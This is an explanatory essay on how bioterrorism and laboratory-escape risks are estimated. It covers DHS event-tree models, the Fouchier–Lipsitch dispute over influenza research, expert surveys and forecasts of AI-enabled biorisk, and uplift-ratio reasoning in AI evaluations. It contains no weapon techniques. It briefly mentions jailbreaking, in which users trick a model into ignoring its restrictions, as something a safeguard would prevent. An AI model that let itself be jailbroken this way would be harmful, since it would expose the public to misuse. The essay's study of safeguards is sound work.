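The committee considered fuzzy logic and other ways of handling deep uncertainty, but concluded that ordinary probability theory was good enough.

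### Three other ways to model a terrorist

The committee proposed three replacements, all of which calculate the attacker's choice from the attacker's goals.

The simplest was a "bioterrorism decision model", which keeps the tree but separates decisions from chance events. Whether the group acquires an agent is still a chance event, but at each decision the software selects the branch that best serves the group's aims.

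The second method has three moves. The government invests in defences that the attacker can see, the attacker responds with the most damaging attack still available, and the government then uses those defences to limit the harm. An analyst can search for the set of investments that makes the attacker's best option least damaging. In the example above, an analyst using this method would reject a vaccine that worked only against X.

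The third method uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each side's best choice depends on the other's. The consequences of an attack are uncertain, so the analyst varies them at random and solves the game again for each set of values. The share of runs in which a biological agent is the attacker's best choice is then used as the probability that the attacker would choose it, which the department had asked experts to guess.

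### The department's reply

DHS (2008) responded to a draft of the review. It agreed that other models were worth exploring and planned work on them from the 2009 financial year, but rejected the advice to abandon the assessment. It pointed out that the committee had called the method "adequate but incomplete" in its interim report. The committee said it had changed its mind because it received the full assessment only after the interim report. The department answered that it had sent copies to the chairman and another key member months earlier.

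The department argued that its experts had already considered the attackers' intelligence. Analysts from the intelligence agencies had discussed what terrorists wanted and how they made decisions before giving a probability. The department said that Stephen Pollock, a committee member, had defended this approach at a 2007 meeting.

It also criticized the proposed replacements for assuming that terrorists know which choice will do the most damage. Even the American government couldn't always predict that after a decade of work on its own models. Attackers choose based on the harm they *think* they will cause, and no data existed on that. In the example above, if the group wrongly believes that X would kill 10,000 people, it will choose X, and X returns to the top of the ranking.

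The department commissioned support from two risk specialists, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt. In their note, they accepted that attack probabilities shift when defences change, and proposed estimating the probabilities for today's defences and again whenever those defences change. They also polled seven experts, including Garrick and Paté-Cornell. Five agreed that event trees are useful for terrorism, and the other two wanted additional methods alongside them. The poll is reasonable support for the general method but little evidence about the 2006 assessment, because the experts were not necessarily familiar with it.

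The committee and the department also disagreed about whether the mathematics was correct. The committee reported statistical mistakes that had "corrupted results". The department said that all but one of the supposed errors were misunderstandings, and that the one real error did not affect the results. Outsiders could not easily settle this, because the government had classified the assessment as secret and released only parts of it.

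The department's best evidence for its ranking was a simpler analysis it ran in parallel, which confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. But two methods can agree because they share mistaken inputs, and nobody had a set of real attacks to test either method against.

The committee was right that an official can't use a tree with fixed probabilities to work out what a new defence is worth. Ezell and von Winterfeldt's remedy of asking the experts again leaves that part of the problem to the experts' judgment. But the department was right that a model of a perfectly informed attacker replaces one guess with another. Some later researchers have tried to combine the approaches. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes one such hybrid, which drops the usual assumption in game theory that each side knows what the other knows, but the analyst still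 has to estimate what the attacker believes.

### The influenza dispute

Laboratory accidents should be easier to model, since nobody intends them. In 2011, controversy arose over two teams, including one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam, that had altered bird flu viruses to spread through the air between mammals. This was gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen a new ability. The American government paused new funding for certain experiments of this type in October 2014 and, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, lifted the pause in December 2017.

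*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the pause and included an illustrative calculation of the risk. High-containment laboratories in the United States recorded four accidental infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. In published models, the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic ranged from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does this work.

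Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, began with the same records but counted people instead of laboratories. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he took the rate to be below one per 70,000 person-years. He then divided by ten for the extra protections in his own laboratory, and lowered the result further because his staff were vaccinated and would receive antiviral drugs after any exposure. For ten workers, he expected less than one infection in a million years.

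He adjusted the chance of onward spread in a similar way. He divided the same 5% to 60% by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, by another 100 because quarantine would leave that worker with at most one contact, and by two because he thought viruses adapted to ferrets would spread less well in humans. He concluded that an infection with onward spread would happen far less often than once in 33 billion years, and called the risk negligible.

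In *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, Klotz (2015) accepted Fouchier's infection rate for the sake of argument but put the chance of a pandemic after an infection at 10%. For a pandemic that killed 140 million people, this gives 14 expected deaths per laboratory per year. Klotz wrote that no ethics board would approve a study with that many expected deaths.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Klotz, using Fouchier's infection rate |
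|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year | 0.2% | below 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5% to 60% | below 0.00025% to 0.003% | 10% |
| Chance of escape and spread per laboratory-year | 0.01% to 0.1% | below 1 in 33 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Deaths in a pandemic | 20 million to 1.6 billion | no figure | 140 million |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 2,000 to 1.6 million | no figure | 14 |

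Fouchier's infection rate is 2,000 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, and his chance of onward spread is 20,000 times lower. Multiplied together, these differences give the factor of 40 million. If Klotz had used the 1 in 100,000 chance of onward spread that Fouchier considered justified, the estimate would have fallen from 14 deaths a year to about one every 700 years.

### Whether the safeguards fail together

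*Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015) challenged nearly all of Fouchier's reductions. By the same rule that limits what can be inferred from 80 years without a catastrophe, a record of no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate of up to 3/2,044, or about 0.15%, which is only slightly below Lipsitch and Inglesby's own 0.2%. They called Fouchier's tenfold reduction for extra protections arbitrary. The recorded infections had also happened in laboratories that already used vaccines and prompt treatment for many pathogens, so subtracting those benefits again counted them twice. Based on clinical data, they thought vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, rather than 100 times.

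Their most important point was that quarantine and treatment help only if somebody notices the exposure. If both work perfectly for every infection that staff detect, but one infection in ten goes unnoticed, the chance of spread is a tenth of the original 5% to 60%, or 0.5% to 6%. That is still 2,000 times higher than Fouchier's range. By multiplying the factors, Fouchier wrongly treated the two safeguards as independent, when both fail if an infection goes unnoticed, just as two pumps on one power supply both fail if the power goes out.

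In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"* (2015), Fouchier conceded that the factor of ten was an assumption that needed more analysis. He also accepted that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses under study, and that safety equipment cannot stop somebody from deliberately removing a virus. He objected that only a little over a handful of laboratories did this work, not the 30 that Klotz had assumed. Using fewer laboratories lowers the total for the whole field but doesn't change the figure of 14 deaths per laboratory.

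Fouchier also fairly objected that the infection records came from many kinds of laboratory, most of them unlike his, where staff handled the virus inside airtight cabinets. The true figure for his laboratory may well have been below 0.01% a year. But reaching one in 33 billion requires a series of large reductions, several of which lacked direct evidence.

He also argued that the next pandemic was orders of magnitude more likely to come from nature, because natural influenza pandemics have occurred about every 30 years. The gap is much smaller under Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper estimate, by which six laboratories would add about 0.6% a year to a natural rate of about 3.3%.

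Both sides had already taken public positions on whether the research should continue. Lipsitch and Inglesby had themselves recommended that people with no personal stake in the outcome direct the official assessment.

### The same problem in nuclear terrorism

Estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism differ in a similar way. Matthew Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, estimated how often groups would try to get a weapon or the material for one, and how often they would succeed. His illustrative inputs gave a 29% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. John Mueller (2009), in *Atomic Obsession*, listed 20 hurdles a terrorist group would have to clear. If the chance of clearing each one is 50%, the chance of clearing them all is about one in a million. Lowering the chance for each hurdle to one in three reduces the overall chance to about one in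 3.5 billion.

Part of the gap arises because Mueller's figures are for a single attempt, while Bunn's covers every attempt in a decade. But a hundred attempts at Mueller's more generous odds would still have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a success. The number of steps matters more. The same plot could be described as five hurdles or as 20, and if the chance of clearing each is 50%, the overall odds are 1 in 32 with five hurdles and about one in a million with 20. An analyst who divides a plot into more steps has to raise the probability of each one to compensate, and can easily raise it too little.

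Groups also differ in ability, so a group that succeeds at one step is more likely to succeed at the next. For example, if half the groups attempting a ten-step plot are competent and have a 90% chance of success at each step, while the other half are inept and have a 30% chance, the average chance at the first step is 60%. Using that average for all ten steps gives a 0.6% chance of completing the plot, almost 30 times lower than the correct answer of about 17%. The correct answer is higher because nearly all the successes come from competent groups, whose chance stays at 90% for every step.

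Here too, a decade without an attack settles little, since Bunn's figure left a 71% chance of exactly that.

### Skills and organisation

Other scholars think these models focus on the wrong things. In *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science*, a policy brief for the journal *International Security*, Vogel (2014) distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge, which they acquire through practice and by working with others. She argues that American assessments have largely neglected tacit knowledge.

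Vogel's main case is the bird flu controversy. An official advisory board had to decide whether terrorists could repeat the experiments if scientific journals published them. Its members read the manuscripts and spoke to the two lead scientists, but they didn't visit the laboratories or hold in-depth interviews with the researchers who had done the work over several years. In her view, they therefore couldn't judge how much of the result depended on skills that no paper would convey.

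In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) draws on the history of the American and Soviet weapons programmes to argue that how a programme organises and manages its people affects whether it can use the knowledge and equipment it has. Aum Shinrikyo's failure despite its money is at least consistent with this.

The critique is a good reason to distrust a model that contains only technical steps, but it doesn't provide a better estimate, because neither scholar gives a probability that a group will have the right skills or manage its staff well. Adding "good management" as one more hurdle may also make the answer worse, because management affects every step. It is better treated as part of the difference between competent and inept groups in the ten-step example. Most groups may then have almost no chance of success and a few a substantial one, so an average probability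 for a "typical" group describes neither. Righetti's six-parameter model has far fewer steps than Mueller's list, but its results also depend on how ability is distributed among the people who try.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A stands for "the argument is sound", then

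P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The published figure is usually just P(X | A). When it is very small, the second term in the equation can be much larger than the first.

Fouchier's estimate illustrates this. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that his argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the true risk is Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure of 0.01% a year. The second half of the equation is then 0.001 × 0.0001, or one in 10 million, which is more than 3,000 times his own upper limit of one in 33 billion. Almost all of the estimated risk then comes from the possibility that he was wrong, and one in 1,000 is a generously low chance of error for an argument with this many disputed steps.

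Experts make errors in the underlying theory, in the model built on it and in the arithmetic, three kinds that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg distinguish. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb, expected an explosion of about six megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react. In biology, Lipsitch and Inglesby first gave the lowest death toll in their range as 2 million, an arithmetic error they corrected to 20 million a few weeks later in *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015).

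Allowing for error matters more when an estimate is very small. If a modeller puts a risk at 20%, a mistake could have made the figure too high or too low. If the figure is one in a billion, an overestimate makes almost no practical difference, but an underestimate could hide a serious danger. To get a better estimate from the equation, somebody still has to judge how likely the argument is to be wrong and how large the risk would be in that case. But the equation does limit how much reassurance anyone should take from a very small number. Mueller's one in 3.5 billion would be credible only if the chance of a serious mistake in his list of hurdles were itself extremely small.

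## How accurate are expert forecasts of biological attacks?

Step-by-step models of bioterrorism rely on experts to estimate probabilities that nobody has measured. Researchers can instead ask experts directly how likely the whole catastrophe is. Collecting such judgements in a structured way is called expert elicitation. In two surveys published in 2025 and 2026, the median answer was a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused outbreak on the scale of 100,000 deaths. Nobody can yet tell whether that figure is accurate, and the next few decades may not settle it, because the most likely result is no such outbreak whether the true chance is 0.3% a year or five times higher.

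### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, a Republican senator from Indiana, polled specialists on the chance of nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks. He and his staff chose 132 people they knew of, and 85 replied, some after Lugar called them. Two of the 21 questions were about "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities".

| Period | Answers | Lowest to highest | Median | Average |
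|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next 5 years | 83 | 0% to 89% | 10% | 19.7% |
| Next 10 years | 79 | 0% to 100% | 20% | 32.6% |

Respondents' estimates of the chance of such an attack within ten years ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The averages are well above the medians because a minority gave very high figures.

Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, reanalysed the survey for the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. Across the eight questions about attacks, 12.3% of answers fell between 50% and 59%, compared with 4.5% in the forties and 3.7% in the sixties. They had only the published charts, which group answers in steps of ten percentage points, but they infer that many people wrote exactly 50%. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, and an average treats that answer the same as a 50% estimate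 from someone who has studied the matter.

Lugar asked for neither ranges nor reasons. Ranges would have helped to tell these respondents apart. Nearly everyone answered nearly every question, so respondents must often have been answering outside their own field. When Booker and colleagues estimated the individual answers from the charts, the type of weapon and the length of the period explained only 8% of the variation, and without the respondents' reasoning, nobody can tell what explains the rest.

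Lugar also didn't define "major" or "numerous", so respondents may have had very different death tolls in mind. The anthrax letters had been sent only about three years before the survey, and recent events tend to push estimates up because they come to mind easily. Righetti cites an earlier warning by the biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz that cognitive biases can affect forecasts of this kind of terrorism.

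Lugar's best-known figure is for all four weapons together: a risk of attack "as high as 50%" over five years and 70% over ten. Booker and colleagues could not find any combination of the averages or medians that produced these numbers. But one comes close. The five-year medians were 10% for nuclear, 10% for biological, 15% for chemical and 25% for radiological attacks. If the four are independent, the chance of at least one is

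1 − (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75) = 48%.

The same calculation for ten years gives 67%. Lugar's staff may have rounded these results up. If so, "dirty bombs", which spread radioactive material, contributed the most to the 50%, and that figure is a poor guide to what the respondents thought about biology.

Lugar had said that his survey was not a scientific poll. He wanted to draw attention to the spread of weapons. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited the survey by mid-2023 and classed 105 of them as uncritical. That label is a little harsh for the 15 of these that raised doubts before using the numbers. Of the 94 documents that quoted specific figures, only 14 mentioned how much the answers varied.

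Other forecasts of the period had even less support. In 2008 a US commission on weapons of mass destruction said terrorists would "more likely than not" use one somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The Cato Institute's *predicting alarmism* criticized the commission for not explaining in over 100 pages how it reached that estimate, beyond saying that it had talked to many experts.

### Were the experts wrong?

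For the biological questions, the evidence doesn't support Booker and colleagues' conclusion that the experts predicted poorly. No attack of the kinds Lugar asked about had occurred when they wrote, but somebody who forecasts a 20% chance of an attack also forecasts an 80% chance of no attack. Even the average ten-year answer, 32.6%, left a 67% chance of no attack.

One of their measures counts an answer as correct only if it was 0%, and just 1% of respondents gave that answer to the ten-year biological question. But an answer of 0% means that an attack is impossible, and a decade without an attack doesn't show that one was impossible.

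They also projected the five-year averages over fifteen years and found that the chance of no attack was around one half for each type of weapon, which they compare to a coin flip. But when a forecast gives an outcome even odds, that outcome is very weak evidence against the forecast, so the comparison is less significant than it seems.

The record counts against the highest individual answers, since a respondent who said 90% gave only a 10% chance to what happened. The four types of weapon together provide a slightly stronger test than biological weapons alone. If the average ten-year answers were right and the four types of attack were independent, the chance of a decade without any of them was 20%, or 33% using the medians. This is mild evidence that the group was too pessimistic. Booker and colleagues also found only a modest change when they combined the nuclear answers, as an illustration,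 with the years that had passed without an attack. The average ten-year estimate fell from 29.2% to 23.2%.

A better reason to doubt these forecasts is that the experts who made them may be inclined to overstate the risk. Booker and colleagues quote Michael Huemer, who argues in *The Problem of Political Authority* that the people most worried about threats to national security are the most likely to become experts in it. The journalist Carl Bialik added that experts gain prominence and funding more easily when the risk is greater. Both points are plausible, but neither helps determine how much to lower the forecasts.

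Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. The median forecast for chemical attacks was 15% over five years and 15% over ten, which implies no added risk after the fifth year. The biological medians are consistent, at 10% over five years and 20% over ten, because a steady risk of 10% every five years comes to 19% over ten.

### Discussion does not settle the matter

Organisers can fix some of these faults by letting people exchange reasons. Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, surveyed 59 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and arguments, and then answer again. Writing during the pause in American funding for influenza experiments, Boddie and colleagues argued that officials could not judge the security risks of such research without first knowing how likely a biological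 attack was, and called such assessments "fraught with uncertainty". Repeated rounds help clear up misunderstandings about the question, but they can't supply missing data, and people may drift towards the group's answer without learning anything.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit research group, ran a tournament in 2022 on threats to humanity. It recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biological risk. Williams notes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that eight of the 14 were graduate students and that the organisers had partly sought out people who study existential risk.

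One question was about an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity (roughly 80 million people) within five years. The median forecasts were as follows.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Biological risk experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

The gap between the experts and the superforecasters was wider for more extreme outcomes. The experts put the chance that an engineered pathogen would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 1%, and the superforecasters at 0.01%. However, only seven of the biological risk experts completed the final survey on that question.

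Participants had money and four months to persuade each other.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the organisers rewarded forecasters for sharing their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much. The forecasters disagreed partly about whether to include attempted attacks and suspected laboratory escapes in the base rate. Most ended up counting only confirmed events, which meant starting from a base rate of zero for most questions about biological weapons.

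The biological risk experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. Their median forecast for the number of biological weapons attacks that would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, for both state and non-state attackers. Yet they gave an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill hundreds of times as many people by the same date. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with the routes by which a catastrophe could happen, or that the experts had other routes in mind. The question format may also explain some of the inconsistency, because someone who thinks there is an 8% chance of one attack could easily answer "zero" when asked for a number of attacks.

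*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* converts the experts' forecasts into average yearly rates, although the experts did not expect the danger to be constant.

The results in this 2023 paper are 0.18% a year until 2030, 0.35% a year from 2030 to 2050, and 0.05% a year for the rest of the century. With so few respondents, one or two different answers could change these results substantially.

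### The 2025 study of AI and epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's next study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters specifically about biological risk from large language models (LLMs), the type of AI system behind chatbots. The experts were better matched to the subject than those in 2022. Most had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

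Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what AI systems could do by early 2026. The median expert estimate was initially 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that an AI system could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers, a marked change from the tournament.

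Lugar's median of 20% over ten years is about 2.2% a year, seven times the 2025 baseline. Lugar's question set no minimum death toll and left out accidents, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

The institute's chart shows a 95% confidence interval around each median. That interval shows how precisely the survey estimates the median, and it would shrink if more people took part, even if they disagreed just as much. The disagreement is clearer in the institute's 2026 survey, which asked a very similar question. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents answered 0.005% or less and a quarter answered 1% or more, so the highest quarter of answers were at least 200 times the lowest quarter.

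Participants also forecast when AI systems would reach the stated abilities. Most expected no system to match the virologists until after 2030, but by April 2025 the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had found that OpenAI's o3 model already did.

Taken literally, the forecasts imply that the risk for 2028 is now 1.5% instead of 0.3%, but there are two reasons to doubt this. First, an expert who expects a milestone in the 2030s and is asked to imagine it in 2026 may picture a world in which AI has advanced much faster in every way, including ways that matter more than the test. Second, when the institute surveyed a new group after o3 had passed, the median was still 0.3%. These were different people, and some may not have known about the result, but if the 1.5% had been a stable judgement about what passing the test means, they would probably have given a higher baseline.

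The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, but at 0.4% if two safeguards were also in place. The first was that AI companies kept their models' parameters private and prevented jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. The second was a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

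Safeguards may cancel less of the added risk than this comparison implies. Screening would also obstruct attackers who don't use AI, so it should lower the 0.3% baseline too. AI's remaining contribution could therefore be larger than the 0.1 percentage points between 0.3% and 0.4%.

### Why nobody can score these forecasts

A weather forecaster who says "30% chance of rain" on a hundred days can check whether it rained on about thirty of them. The epidemic forecasts can't be checked this way because they are for a single year, 2028, which will give only one result.

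Suppose instead that the two main figures, 0.3% and 1.5%, were rival forecasts for every year from now on. Each year without an epidemic favours the lower one, but only slightly, because the lower forecast gave that outcome a 99.7% chance and the higher one gave it 98.5%. After n such years the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one forecast over the other, is (0.997/0.985)^n. Many statisticians would call a ratio of 20 strong evidence. Reaching it takes

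n = ln 20 / ln(0.997/0.985) ≈ 247 years.

After ten years without an epidemic, the likelihood ratio between the two forecasts is only 1.13, so someone who started out undecided would be about 53% confident in the lower one. Even if the annual risk were exactly 0.3%, the chance of going 247 years without an epidemic would be only 48%.

An epidemic in 2028 wouldn't show which forecast is right either. It would favour the higher forecast by five to one, because 1.5% is five times 0.3%, but about 133 years without another epidemic would then cancel that out. Forecasts that are much further apart are no easier to tell apart. The quartiles of the 2026 survey were 0.005% and 1%, and it would take about 300 years without an epidemic to favour the lower figure by 20 to one.

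Tournaments usually grade people with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In a year without an epidemic, the forecaster who said 0.3% scores 0.000009 and the one who said 1.5% scores 0.000225. One epidemic would erase the lead that the forecaster who said 0.3% had built up over 110 years without one. Righetti cites a similar point from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government: checking predictions of rare events against the past yields little information.

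Organisers could get results sooner by asking about hundreds of different rare events at once. If one forecaster gave each of 250 unrelated events a 0.3% chance of happening within a year and another gave each a 1.5% chance, the first would expect about one event and the second about four. This would be a fair test of how well people judge small probabilities in general, but it would remain uncertain whether the winner also understood biological attacks.

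### A forecast that researchers could check

The institute took a different approach to the problem in its 2026 study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result of a laboratory trial before it was known. The trial tested whether LLMs from mid-2025 helped novices complete three tasks involved in building a virus, and it found no significant benefit.

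| | Novices with internet only | Novices with internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual share who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters came closest, virologists were furthest off, and biosecurity experts were in between. The groups were small, and none of the differences Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant at the 5% level. When they repeatedly redrew the samples at random, the order of the three groups stayed the same more than 75% of the time, which is moderate evidence that the superforecasters really were better at this question.

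Forecasters also erred in opposite directions in the two studies. In the 2025 study, participants expected AI systems to take years longer to pass a virology test than they actually did. In this one, participants expected AI to help novices in the laboratory far more than it did. No simple correction, such as assuming that forecasters always underrate AI, would have improved both sets of forecasts.

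Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 participants answered again. They had expected 27% of the AI-assisted novices to succeed, and had since learned that 5.2% did. When they estimated the chance of an outbreak in 2028 that would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, 26 lowered their earlier estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This change is small given how much they had overestimated the novices' success, but it makes sense if they thought that novices with chatbots account for only a small part of the danger, or that later models would do better.

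The estimates also became much more alike. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign that seeing real results and other people's forecasts leads to greater agreement. Participants received both at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. If the trial results caused the narrowing, they produced agreement that four months of argument in the 2022 tournament had not. If participants merely moved towards the median, though, their estimates may be no more accurate than before.

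Participants also estimated the risk if the trial were repeated with newer models. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold uplift, the median risk estimate rose from the original 0.3% to 0.7%, a little more than double. If 50% succeeded with AI, it rose to 1.3%.

A fivefold uplift for novices could raise the total risk by less than fivefold, because the risk from states, skilled scientists and laboratory accidents would stay the same. If novices account for a third of the baseline risk, and their chance of causing an outbreak rises in proportion to their laboratory success, multiplying that third by five makes the total 2.3 times as large, which matches the forecast. The participants may have reasoned differently.

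Another reason not to rely on the doubling is that participants gave a higher risk estimate when told to assume a success rate close to the one they already expected. Before they knew the result, they expected 27% of AI-assisted novices to succeed, and their median risk estimate was 0.3%. When they were told to assume 25%, their estimate was 0.7%. The comparison isn't exact, because they had also expected more of the novices without AI to succeed. But the gap suggests that people respond partly to being given an assumption, so asking them "what if AI could do this?" may by itself raise their estimates.

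### Does skill on near-term questions carry over?

The superforecasters' better predictions about the trial are some reason to trust their lower estimates of catastrophe as well. Most superforecasters are not laboratory scientists, yet as a group they answered a question about laboratory work more accurately than the virologists did, so their forecasting skill seems to extend to unfamiliar subjects.

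But predicting a catastrophe means choosing between figures such as 0.1% and 1%, rather than 8% and 30% as in the trial. Ordinary tournaments hardly reward that skill, so a forecaster could win them for years without learning it. Under Brier scoring, the average penalty for a wrong probability is the square of the error. Saying 30% when the true chance is 20% adds a penalty of 0.01. Saying 1% when the true chance is 0.1% adds only 0.00008, over a hundred times less, although it makes the expected number of deaths ten times too high.

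Williams, one of the institute's researchers, points out that the superforecasters earned their record mostly on short-run questions and considers it an open question whether their skill extends to long-run ones. Ezra Karger, a colleague who helped run the 2022 tournament, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

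In the 2026 study, the people who best predicted the near-term result still disagreed widely about the larger risk. Parry and colleagues identified the 15 people who had most accurately predicted the novice trial, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. The 15 forecasters' median estimate for an outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, somewhat below the whole group's 0.3%. The middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a seventyfold difference.

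Near-term questions are more useful for testing the reasons behind an estimate. An expert whose estimate is high because they believe chatbots already turn novices into competent virologists should lower it after a trial like this one. An expert who worries mainly about state laboratories has no reason to change theirs. Lugar's respondents never gave their reasons, so twenty years later nobody can tell which of them had a good argument and which had guessed.

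## Why do evaluators compare instead of stating a probability?

AI developers have to decide whether to release each new model, and nobody can check a forecast of a biological catastrophe in time to inform that decision. Developers also lack the failure records that nuclear engineers rely on, and their estimates are mostly qualitative, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Evaluators therefore tend to ask how much better an attacker would do with a model than without it, which they can sometimes answer accurately without knowing how likely an attack is.

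### How the unknown factors cancel

With harm per success split into two factors, the formula for expected harm becomes

expected deaths per year = N × p × s × D,

where N is the number of attempts per year, p is the chance that an attempt ends in the release of a pathogen, s is the chance that a release starts an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths in an epidemic. If an AI model changes only p, from p₀ to p₁, then

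risk with AI / risk without AI = (N × p₁ × s × D) / (N × p₀ × s × D) = p₁ / p₀.

N, s and D cancel out of the ratio, so an evaluator can calculate it without knowing any of them. In the invented example below, two analysts agree that AI raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3% but disagree about everything else.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 5 | 0.1 |
| Chance that a release starts an epidemic | 10% | 1% |
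| Deaths per epidemic | 1 million | 50,000 |
| Expected deaths per year without AI | 500 | 0.05 |
| Expected deaths per year with AI | 1,500 | 0.15 |
| Ratio | 3 | 3 |
| Deaths per year added by AI | 1,000 | 0.1 |

Two people whose estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 10,000 can both think that AI triples it. Researchers could test that claim with an experiment, at least on a harmless substitute task, but they couldn't use one to find out how many people will attempt an attack next year.

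The unknown factors cancel only in a ratio. They all remain in a difference, such as the number of deaths that AI adds, N × s × D × (p₁ − p₀). Marginal risk, the real-world risk that an AI system adds, is also a difference, so the two analysts can agree completely about uplift and still disagree 10,000-fold about marginal risk.

### Where the cancellation breaks down

AI may also lead more people to attempt an attack. If it doubles the chance of success and triples the number of attempts, the risk rises sixfold, but a laboratory trial would show only the doubling, because the researchers decide how many people take part. The two effects are probably linked, since technical difficulty is often given as the reason so few terrorists have attempted biological attacks. If attempts rise in proportion to the chance of success, doubling that chance quadruples the risk.

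AI also helps some people more than others. The overall ratio is then a weighted average,

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …,

where r is the factor by which AI multiplies the risk from one group of potential attackers and w is that group's share of the risk without AI. If AI multiplies only the risk from novices, by ten, the total rises by 9% if novices account for 1% of the baseline and 5.5-fold if they account for half. To choose between these answers, an evaluator has to know where the baseline risk comes from, which is one of the things the ratio was supposed to make unnecessary.

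A successful attack could also become deadlier. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 meeting in Washington where more than 50 experts discussed this. Some worried mainly that chatbots would give more people access to biological knowledge, while others were more concerned about specialised design tools that could extend what skilled scientists can do. Those tools might raise s or D without helping novices, so a trial with novices would miss the effect. AI could also lower D if it helped researchers develop vaccines faster.

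The ratio is undefined if an attack was impossible without AI, because p₀ is then zero. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds. A ratio suits the "High" threshold, which covers increases in existing risks, but not "Critical", which covers qualitatively new dangers with no ready precedent, such as a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI defines the biological part of Critical by what the model can do, without comparing it to earlier tools.

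### Marginal risk

Much of the current language of marginal risk comes from a dispute over open models, whose developers publish the internal parameters for anyone to download and alter. Some researchers had warned that open models would help people make biological weapons. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) objected that such warnings often lacked a comparison. An open model could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but so could the internet. They defined marginal risk as the additional risk to society compared with closed models, existing technologies or another relevant reference point. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), an earlier policy brief by some of this group had already recommended this approach.

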